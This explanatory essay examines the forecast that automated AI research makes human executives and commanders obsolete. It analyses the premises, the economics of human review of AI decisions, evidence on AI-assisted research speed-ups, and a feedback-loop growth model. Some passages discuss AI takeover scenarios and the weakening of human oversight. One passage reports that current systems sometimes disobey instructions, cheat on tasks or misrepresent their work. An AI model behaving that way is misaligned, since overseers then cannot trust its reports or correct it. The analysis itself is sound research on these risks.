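# Automated AI research and the obsolescence of human decision-makers in the economy and the military

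## The forecast and the premises it rests on

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design, build and test better AI systems. Some researchers forecast that it would start a rapid sequence in which AI improves much faster than before, AI systems soon make better decisions than people, and companies and armed forces that keep people in charge lose to those that do not. Decision-makers are people whose choices commit an organisation's money, staff or force, such as a chief executive or a commander. A handover happens when these choices pass from people to machines, either by formal rule or because people stop overruling the machines.

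### From Good to Cotra

In the 1950s and 60s, the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good saw that AI able to help with AI research would speed that research up, according to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. In 1965, Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. "Intelligence explosion" now usually means a sharp, AI-driven acceleration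 of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less.

Much of Good's argument depends on his definition. A machine that outperforms everyone at every intellectual task is better than they are at designing machines, running a company and planning a military campaign. Good therefore did not have to ask whether a machine that excels at designing machines would also excel at other tasks.

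Ajeya Cotra gave the argument a newer form in 2023, when she was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation. She had earlier written a long report on when AI might transform the world, which drew on comparisons between artificial neural networks and the human brain. In spring 2023, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast, she had just started a blog, Planned Obsolescence, with Kelsey Piper.

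In an April post there, *AIs accelerating AI research* (2023), Cotra quoted Good and objected that his passage calls to mind an all-or-nothing switch. People do all the AI research until they build one machine that surpasses them at everything, and then the machine does all of it. Large language models, which learn to write from large amounts of text, could already do a little of the work. GPT-4, released that March, could write code, suggest experiments and help find bugs. One researcher she knew put off coding for six hours because ChatGPT was down.

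Cotra instead describes a loop in which researchers hand a small share of their work to the current models, which makes the next generation somewhat easier to design and train. The new models can handle harder and more varied tasks, so researchers delegate more to them and progress speeds up again. If nothing fundamental blocks the loop, models end up doing all the work. Cotra thought that what she called the "obsolescence regime" would probably come soon after that, and in a footnote she guessed it would take less than a year.

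Another footnote addresses the objection that calculators, search engines and better programming languages all made researchers more productive without setting off an explosion. Cotra replied that models could bring larger and broader gains, and that these gains could keep growing with every jump in scale. In 2023 a few anecdotes supported this prediction, and she said she would love to see more systematic data.

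Her colleague Tom Davidson put numbers on the last turn of the loop in a guest post, Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow* (2023). His argument rests on compute, the hardware and processing time that developers use to train AI systems, run them and test ideas. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a model owns enough hardware to run a great many copies. For GPT-4 he reckoned as follows:

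- Training took about 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations over an assumed four months, so the hardware performed about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.
- The model needs about 10¹² operations to produce one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The same hardware could therefore produce about 3 million tokens a second.
- At ten tokens a second per task, that is enough for 300,000 tasks at once.

Davidson then assumed that each new generation would be ten times larger and would learn from ten times as much data. Training compute would then grow a hundredfold, but the compute needed to generate each token would grow only tenfold, so a developer could run ten times as many copies with each generation. Two generations after GPT-4, OpenAI could run tens of millions of copies. If each copy matched an average OpenAI researcher, the company's research workforce would grow from hundreds to tens of millions,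 a factor of 100,000. His best guess was that AI would take less than a year to go from expert level at AI research to being able to overthrow humanity easily.

The calculation estimates only the number of workers. How much faster a workforce of that size would make progress depends on how quickly research runs into diminishing returns, and Davidson himself called it hard to know. He also pointed out that companies could choose not to use AI in this way, though he expected them to be strongly tempted.

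### The obsolescence regime

*What we're doing here* (Cotra, 2023), the blog's first post, introduced the regime as a possible but not certain future in which AI makes "all the most important decisions". This defines the regime by who makes the decisions, without specifying how intelligent the machines are or how many people still have work.

In a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described a similar end state in terms of output. Until now, if everyone in a sector of the economy had stopped working, its output would have fallen to zero, since tractors do not plough fields by themselves. She named three stages beyond this. At "adequacy", machines alone can produce something, however little. At "parity", a sector would lose more output by giving up its machines than by giving up its people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. She expected AI research to reach adequacy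 within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within one more year. This roughly fits what she told 80,000 Hours in February 2026, which was that AI will, probably in the early 2030s, outdo the best human experts at any task a person can do remotely from a computer.

After AI research, the production of chips, electricity and robots would go through the same stages. Once AI reaches supremacy in a sector, a company that employs people produces less than a rival that employs none. Cotra wrote that once machines reach supremacy in making more AI, every country is "wholly reliant on its entirely-automated military", if only for protection against everyone else's, as she put it in another 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence.

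Reliance of this kind does not meet Cotra's 2023 definition of the obsolescence regime. Her claim about reliance covers only goals whose achievement an outsider could check, such as launching something into space, mining ore or blowing something up, and in each case somebody has already decided what to do. A government could depend entirely on automated forces and still decide for itself whether to go to war, whereas under the 2023 definition AI makes that decision too.

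### Five premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. AI systems come to do AI research themselves.
2. This greatly speeds up AI progress.
3. The resulting systems decide better than people in business and war, and not only in research.
4. Competition makes organisations hand decisions over to these systems.
5. Law, custom and cost do not stop the organisations from doing so.

Premise 1 sets the forecast's starting condition, which is that AI research is fully automated. In the strict sense, this means that research needs no human contribution. Cotra's working definition is looser and is met if the leading AI company could dismiss its entire technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25 per cent. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, said that by January 2026 AI systems had become "increasingly integral parts of the research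 pipeline" at leading companies. Some observers took this as a sign that full automation was on its way. The forecast concerns only what happens once research is automated, so if that never happens, the forecast will not apply, but it will not be wrong. The other four premises support the conclusion itself, which no longer follows if any one of them is false.

If premise 2 is false, automating research saves AI companies money on salaries, but AI improves at about its old pace. Machines might still overtake executives and commanders one day, but the automation of research would be no reason to expect this within a year.

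If premise 3 is false, AI improves very fast at some things, but people remain the better decision-makers. 80,000 Hours allows for an outcome like this, in which AI becomes extremely capable in narrow areas such as mathematics and coding while the economy carries on much as before.

The case for premise 4, on competition, draws on economics and history. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might gradually lose influence to AI, cites work by MacInnes and colleagues, who hold that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar argument about the military. It argues that military leaders who compare AI with human operators will "inevitably conclude" that AI should replace them, and that holding back may look irresponsible. But a company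 with no close rival can keep a worse decision-maker for years, and so can an army that is not fighting anyone. Where competition is weak, people could stay in charge even if better machines exist.

Premise 5 concerns what could slow diffusion, the spread of a technology after its invention. A law might require human review, meaning that a person checks a machine's decision and can reverse it before it takes effect. Customers might refuse to deal with a company that no person runs. Writing on Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Cotra doubted that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption by more than a couple of years once the capabilities existed. But she was writing about the AI industry, and her reasons were that it faces little regulation, does not mainly serve consumers, and has a culture that favours new technology. Those reasons do not all apply to a bank or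 an army.

The conclusion needs all of these premises, so moderate doubts about each can add up to substantial doubt about the conclusion. If a reader gives each of premises 2 to 5 a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is about 66 per cent.

Premise 3, the step from research to business and war, is the premise writers most often assume without argument. Good included it in his definition, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) says that human-level agents "would, by definition, be able to do everything a human could do". Cotra's April 2023 post goes from automated research to the obsolescence regime in a single sentence. The 2026 paper on arms control mentions that machines are faster, potentially cheaper and free from human limitations, but this does not show that they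 make good decisions.

Cotra did offer a short argument in 2026. She wrote that the systems produced by accelerated research would probably learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data than current systems need. That would help with wars and mergers, which are rare and leave little data to learn from. Her examples, however, are mining, electrical engineering and chip manufacture, where a learner finds out fairly soon whether something works. The same is true of much AI research, which gives verifiable feedback, a quick and reliable signal of whether an answer was right, such as a passed test. A board that approves a merger, by contrast, may wait years to find out whether it worked, and it never sees what would have happened without the deal.

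### Job loss and takeover

The forecast is about who makes decisions, though many people hear it as a claim about employment. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses the name "replacement doctrine" for the view that AI will carry out some or most of the tasks people now perform, faster and more cheaply. Machines could do most of that work while a human board still decided what they should make, and a company could let AI set its strategy but keep thousands of employees. In the fastest scenario that 80,000 Hours describes, a single company could gain many times the intellectual capacity of the whole scientific community before there was significant unemployment.

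In an interview with 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, observed that nobody wants to hire 12-year-olds, even at a dollar an hour. He said adults may come to look the same way compared with machines, so that involving them in anything important, including decisions, seems irresponsible. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, agreed, but also granted that economists have good reasons to expect mass unemployment to take quite a while.

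The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) adds to the confusion because people use it to mean different things. Cotra recalled a panel whose moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. About seven of the ten panellists expected it by 2030, yet eight of the ten thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. When she pressed them, some fell back on a much weaker definition. A forecast about who makes an organisation's decisions is harder to reinterpret in this way.

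The forecast is that owners will hand decisions to AI willingly, because they expect to gain by it, not that AI will seize power against their wishes. The abstract of *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, describes people losing influence "without any coordinated power-seeking" by machines. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* summarises a newspaper article in which Duvenaud drew the same distinction. He argued that AI companies are racing to prevent rogue takeovers while machines quietly outcompete people everywhere. A handover could still make a takeover easier. Cotra wrote that once every military is automated, AI systems could take over the world trivially "if they wanted to", and the five premises don't settle whether they would. She also thought it plausible that AI could seize and keep control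 before then, while it still depended on people for key physical work.

Cotra, now at the AI evaluation organisation METR, also makes a separate forecast about "self-sufficient" AI, which could keep making copies of itself even if every human died. In January 2026 she thought it more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never happen, and in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* he and Cotra debate robots, tacit knowledge and profit incentives. Even if Lee is right about all of these, AI could still replace executives, because a company can take its strategy from a machine and still hire electricians.

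## When is a human decision-maker obsolete? A test

A person is obsolete in a decision when removing that person would not make the outcome worse. The test applies to one kind of decision at a time. A chief executive may be obsolete in setting prices but still necessary for choosing which markets to enter.

There are three arrangements to compare: a person decides alone, a machine decides alone, or a machine decides and a person reviews the decision. Once machines outperform people, the test is whether the machine does better with human review or without it. Comparing a person alone with a machine alone doesn't answer this, because a machine that makes fewer mistakes than any person may still make some that a person would notice, in which case a reviewer is worth keeping. Showing that people do better with a machine's help than without it doesn't answer it either, because the machine might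 do better still if they left it alone.

### When human review pays

A reviewer reduces losses by catching the machine's errors and adds to them by reversing sound decisions. Review also takes time. Five quantities determine whether it is worth having:

- *p* is the machine's error rate.
- *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches.
- *f* is the share of its sound decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses.
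- *L* is the loss from one wrong decision.
- *d* is the cost of delaying one decision for review.

Without review, the average loss per decision is p·L. With review, it is the sum of the errors the reviewer misses, p·(1−c)·L, the sound decisions the reviewer spoils, (1−p)·f·L, and the delay, d. Review pays when this sum is smaller than p·L, which simplifies to:

p·c·L > (1−p)·f·L + d

The left side is the loss that review prevents, and the right side is the loss it causes. The formula assumes that catching an error leads to the right decision and that all wrong decisions cause the same loss.

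In an example with invented numbers, a reviewer catches 30 per cent of errors and wrongly reverses 1 per cent of sound decisions. Each wrong decision causes a loss of 100 units, and the delay from each review causes a loss of 0.2. If the machine errs 10 per cent of the time, review prevents an average loss of 3.0 units per decision and causes a loss of 1.1, so it is worthwhile. If the machine errs 2 per cent of the time, review prevents a loss of only 0.6 and causes a loss of 1.18. The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but the organisation does better without one when the machine's error rate is below about 3.9 per cent.

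If delay does no harm, L drops out of the formula, and review is worthwhile whenever p/(1−p) is greater than f/c. High stakes alone are therefore a weaker reason for keeping a reviewer than they seem, because they increase the benefit of catching a bad decision and the harm from reversing a good one by the same proportion.

Review can become worthwhile again if some errors are far worse than others. Suppose the machine with the 2 per cent error rate also makes a disastrous error in 0.1 per cent of cases, with a loss of 10,000, and the reviewer catches 30 per cent of these too. That adds 0.001 × 0.3 × 10,000 = 3.0 to the gain from review, which rises to 3.6 against a cost of about 1.18. The gain exceeds the cost as long as the reviewer catches at least about 6 per cent of the disastrous errors. An experiment with a few hundred decisions would probably include no disastrous errors, so it could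 make a valuable reviewer look useless.

### People and machines together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

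That average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the machine at the task, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the machine was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output, which is close to human review. Results also varied with the type of task. Combinations lost 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and gained 0.19 when they created something such as a text or an image, although this gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

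Few of those experiments used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The same three researchers have since built a meta-analysis in which AI agents find the studies and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version of *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse by 0.35 than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone. Without outlying experiments, the second difference was 0.20. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some extracted numbers may be wrong, but the pattern matches the one they had found by conventional methods.

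Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not whether the people are still necessary.

Several of the full comparisons come from medicine. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored only two points higher than those without it (76 per cent against 74 per cent), while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

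*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, tested a more careful procedure. The clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis, and the AI then wrote a synthesis that pointed out where the two agreed and disagreed. This helped the clinicians considerably, but they still did no better than the AI alone. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* had a similar result on five cases. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, by contrast, physicians edited AI-drafted explanations about end-of-life care. Health professionals rated the edited versions above both the physicians' own texts and the unedited drafts.

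| Task and measure | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews, accuracy | 55% | 69% | 73% | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 |
| Classifying bird images, accuracy | 81% | 90% | 73% | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 |
| Diagnosis, accuracy | 75% | 82–85% | 90% | *From Tool to Teammate* |
| Traditional Chinese medicine, total score | 29.0 | 33.6 | 33.8 | *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* |
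| End-of-life explanations, estimated share rated 4 or higher | 65% | 85% | 53% | *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts* |

In the two diagnostic studies, the gap between the AI alone and the AI with a clinician was not statistically significant. The clinicians may have added nothing, or the studies may have been too small to show a modest benefit or harm. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies by Liu and colleagues, who found that clinician-AI teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

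Machines do not always make better decisions than humans. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a randomised trial in which a judge setting bail received an algorithm's risk scores in some cases but not in others. The scores did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the scores, or with a large language model, made the decisions less accurate, so on this measure the judge was not obsolete.

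How people and machines divide the work also matters. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. The studies differed in other ways too, so Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for further experiments. A company that finds its managers make a machine's decisions worse could try giving them a different part of the job before dismissing them.

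### How many errors reviewers catch

A reviewer may miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. These results put c at roughly 20 to 46 per cent among people who could usually do the task themselves.

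Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, also measured how often people reject good advice. They gave 359 people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, and let 238 of them consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles and a confident wrong one on others. People who consulted it rejected 20 per cent of its wrong answers and 7 per cent of its right ones. Access to the chatbot also raised their confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 per cent, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

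With these rates as c and f, and assuming delay does no harm, review improves results only if the machine is wrong more than about 27 per cent of the time. This estimate is rough and probably overstates how much reviewers help, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may replace it with another wrong one. Solving puzzles with a chatbot also differs from reviewing decisions professionally.

Participants did better in another of Shaw and Nave's experiments when they earned money for correct answers and learned at once whether each answer was right. They rejected 42 per cent of the wrong answers and still only 8 per cent of the right ones, which lowers the threshold to about 16 per cent. Immediate feedback is easy to provide for puzzles, but a board reviewing a proposed merger cannot get it.

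More effort also raises the share of errors caught. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on draft company accounts containing deliberate mistakes. The reviewer caught none of them without looking anything up, 32 per cent with one lookup, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. Each lookup takes time, so a higher c comes with a higher d. Better tools can improve both. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant helped people check whether requests for court judgments met the legal requirements. Their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and they took over 25 per cent less time.

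The accounts experiment suggests a harder test for human reviewers. Since a second machine can do the checking, a person has to catch errors that both machines miss. People may still catch some, because machines can share weaknesses. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence when the systems have the same blind spots.

They also expect human reviewers to get worse. In their economic model, people become experts by doing routine work, so automating junior jobs leaves fewer people who can later check the machines. There is a little evidence of a related effect. Shaw and Nave cite a study of endoscopy in which physicians who repeatedly deferred to AI became worse at diagnosis without it. The case for human review weakens both when the machine's error rate falls and when reviewers lose skill.

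### Approval in name only

An organisation can keep a person formally in charge long after a machine has taken over the actual decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a boss can always overrule a subordinate's proposal, but if she knows little about the options, she does better to approve it, because her own choice would probably be worse.

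Let E be the probability that the boss informs herself about the options, and e the probability that the subordinate does. B is her gain from the project she would like best, and α is the fraction of that gain she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. Before she pays for her own effort, her expected gain is:

E·B + (1−E)·e·α·B

Suppose a machine takes the subordinate's place, and the boss has time to study only 5 per cent of its proposals. If e is 90 per cent and α is 0.8, she can expect 0.05B from the choices she makes herself and 0.684B from proposals she approves without studying. More than nine-tenths of her expected gain therefore comes from decisions she does not really control. She approves these proposals because rejecting them would leave her worse off. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that move real authority to subordinates, and a machine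 that rapidly produces many proposals creates both.

A reviewer who approves everything catches no errors and spoils no sound decisions, so c and f are both zero and the reviewer's only effect is delay. By the test, such a reviewer is obsolete even if the machine is bad. But a low rate of reversals doesn't prove that a reviewer is approving everything without checking, because a careful reviewer of an excellent machine would also rarely reverse anything. An organisation can tell the two apart by deliberately inserting errors, as Dratsch and colleagues did, and seeing whether the reviewer catches them.

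Many safeguards assume that the reviewer has real authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls human oversight the safeguard that every legal regime relies on, and examines what must be true of the person for it to work. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that merely placing a person in front of a military machine gives a false sense of security. Intervention can also add risk. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot should "remain out of the loop", according to the flight manual, because the computer sets the angle of the aircraft and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot still monitors the launch and remains responsible.

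People don't always defer, however. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research by Stevenson on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits. It also distinguishes between people "in the loop", who approve each decision, people "on the loop", who step in when something looks wrong, and people "over the loop", who set the objectives and check overall results. A person could be obsolete at approving individual decisions and still be the right one to set the objectives.

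### Prediction and judgment

Economists have a reason to think setting objectives is different. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) divides a decision into prediction, which estimates what is or will be true, and judgment, which determines how good or bad each outcome would be. A decision-maker picks the action x with the highest expected payoff u(x, θ), where θ is the unknown state of the world. Prediction supplies the probability of each state, and judgment supplies u.

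One of their examples is a bank that must approve or refuse a credit card payment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine estimates a 5 per cent chance of fraud, and a fraud would cost the bank $1,000. Approving the payment then has an expected cost of $50. If refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 in goodwill, refusal has an expected cost of $19 and the bank should refuse. If it costs $80, refusal has an expected cost of $76 and the bank should approve. The prediction is the same in both cases, but the decision changes with the cost of refusing an honest customer.

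The same division applies to the test for obsolescence. An organisation can measure p, c and f, at least if somebody has settled what counts as an error, but L depends on what the organisation values. Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only people can supply judgment, because AI at the time could not work out a person's payoffs beyond rudimentary experiments. Under that assumption, better prediction makes human judgment more valuable, as long as judgment isn't too difficult. Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay later applied the argument to war.

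Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb have since refined this argument in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), which separates the ability to spot an opportunity from the ability to know which action to take in a given situation. In their model, computers and AI always make spotting opportunities more valuable, but only sometimes make choosing the right action more valuable. This is a weaker defence of human decision-makers, because choosing the right action is a large part of what executives and commanders do.

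The test needs an agreed measure of loss. A business simulation can provide one by scoring every player on a single number, such as the final bank balance. Elsewhere people often disagree about how to measure loss. A judge deciding whether to detain a defendant risks either releasing someone who will commit a new crime or jailing someone harmless. More accurate forecasts would reduce both kinds of mistake, but they would not settle how many harmless people a town may jail to prevent one crime, or who should decide that. People who weigh these harms differently could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the judge is obsolete.

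### Can machines learn what people want?

One reply is that judgment can become a prediction problem too, if a machine learns to predict what a person would choose. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested this with 267 people, who chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They later made 13 similar choices themselves. An agent given only a person's past choices predicted 74 per cent of the new ones, and an agent given only the written instructions predicted 71 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions.

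So a machine can learn part of what somebody wants without an explanation, and people are rather bad at explaining it. When Ellis and Huang asked AI to write the instructions, the resulting agents did about as well as those given the choices. Participants also had to pick one of their two agents to act for them, and they chose the more accurate one no more often than chance. People may therefore struggle to tell whether a machine has learned what they want.

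Lotteries are an easy case because they pay out in money and a person can make a dozen such choices in a few minutes. A company considering the only large merger in its history has no comparable record to learn from. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares preferences to contracts, which nobody can write to cover every situation.

Managers' goals are often unclear as well. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested four language models on 30 business scenarios with vague or conflicting instructions. Once people had cleared up the ambiguities, the models gave better advice on strategic, tactical and day-to-day decisions. Some models challenged instructions based on a mistake, but others went along with them. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may need less clarification. Catalini and colleagues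 expect AI agents that plan and learn by themselves to take over more and more of the judgment that economists have reserved for people, though their argument is theoretical.

Perfect knowledge of what each person wants would not resolve conflicts between people. Shareholders may want to close a factory that its workers want to keep open, and a machine that fully understood both groups would still need a rule for weighing their interests. People keep the most important decision if they choose that rule, even if the machine makes all the later decisions. If they let the machine choose the rule too, they have entered the obsolescence regime as Cotra defined it in 2023.

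## Does automating AI research speed up AI progress?

AI systems now write most of the code at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but people still closely supervise most of the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports the company's own figures. AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

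The 26 per cent figure is the better guide to premise 1, because writing code is only part of research, which also involves deciding what to try, designing experiments and interpreting the results. OpenAI reports that it uses AI in practically every part of the company, and Google reports using it in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas. These statements show how widely people use the tools, but not how much of the work the tools do.

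The best systems now complete AI research tasks that take an expert hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. One automated pipeline came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, although workshops can have laxer standards than the main programme.

The systems still fail in ways that require people to step in. According to Chan and colleagues, they sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. GPT-6, an OpenAI model from 2026, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that take experienced researchers hours or days. On these figures, Anthropic is well short of full automation, even by Cotra's looser definition.

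### When full automation might come

METR, where Cotra works, tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. That length doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the faster trend continues, AI systems will be able to complete projects that take a human expert several months by mid-2028. They add that people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years.

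The date depends heavily on which trend continues. The paper appeared in September 2026, about 21 months before mid-2028. Seven doublings in that time would increase the length of task a system can finish from one day to 128 working days, or about six months. The older pace would allow only three doublings, which would bring it to eight days. A system that can finish a six-month project might still need people to choose the project.

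In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thought it quite plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that automated researchers could then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Some forecasts from late 2026 are close to his date. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, possible in 2027. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote in November that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

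### Has progress already sped up?

Both November forecasts respond to a METR investigation at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

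The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score for a model's general ability. Since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

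Outsiders cannot fully check whether automating AI research speeds up AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers.

One objection is that research compute explains much of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. When he counts this compute separately, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR's remark about compute concerned training runs, so it does not address his objection.

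The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggested another cause in a November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same factor, but only in late 2025, so the company may simply have benefited from the same kind of training a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this account. Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

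The evidence that progress has sped up is therefore better than the evidence that AI research assistance caused the speedup. If better training methods gave Anthropic a one-time increase in pace, its progress should continue at the new pace in 2027, but if AI assistance is the main cause and keeps improving, the pace should rise again.

Even if METR is right about the cause, a large gain in researchers' productivity produced a much smaller gain in progress. Cotra estimates the difference in steps:

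1. A model's capability depends on algorithms and on training compute. If the two had contributed equally and only algorithms sped up, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for two to three times.
2. Better algorithms depend on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If these matter equally, speeding up algorithms by a given factor takes the square of that factor in labour, or about four to nine times.
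3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic staff informally report that AI makes them about twelve times as productive, which is close to Cotra's estimate. She regards this as a sign of how strongly AI already helps. It also shows how much of that help can be lost before it improves the finished model. This loss could grow or shrink as machines take over the remaining work.

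### A model of the feedback loop

In the loop that Good and Cotra described, better AI supplies more research labour, which produces still better AI. Against this, each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Chan and colleagues combine the two effects in an equation that economists use for innovation. Here A is software quality, meaning how much AI work a company can get from fixed hardware, and g is its growth rate:

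g = c·L^λ·A^(−β)

- L is the amount of research labour, human or automated.
- λ determines how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.6, doubling the workforce raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for results.
- β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the workforce stays the same, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by about 24 per cent.
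- c is a constant.

While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Full automation changes this. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many automated researchers, so L is proportional to A. Writing L as k·A, where k is another constant, gives:

g = c·k^λ·A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, r. Fully automated progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1.

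The table shows two hypothetical cases in which the first doubling takes six months. At a constant pace, ten doublings would take 60 months.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort, r | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | 1.11 times |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 15.3 months |
| Time for all ten doublings | 35 months | 100 months |

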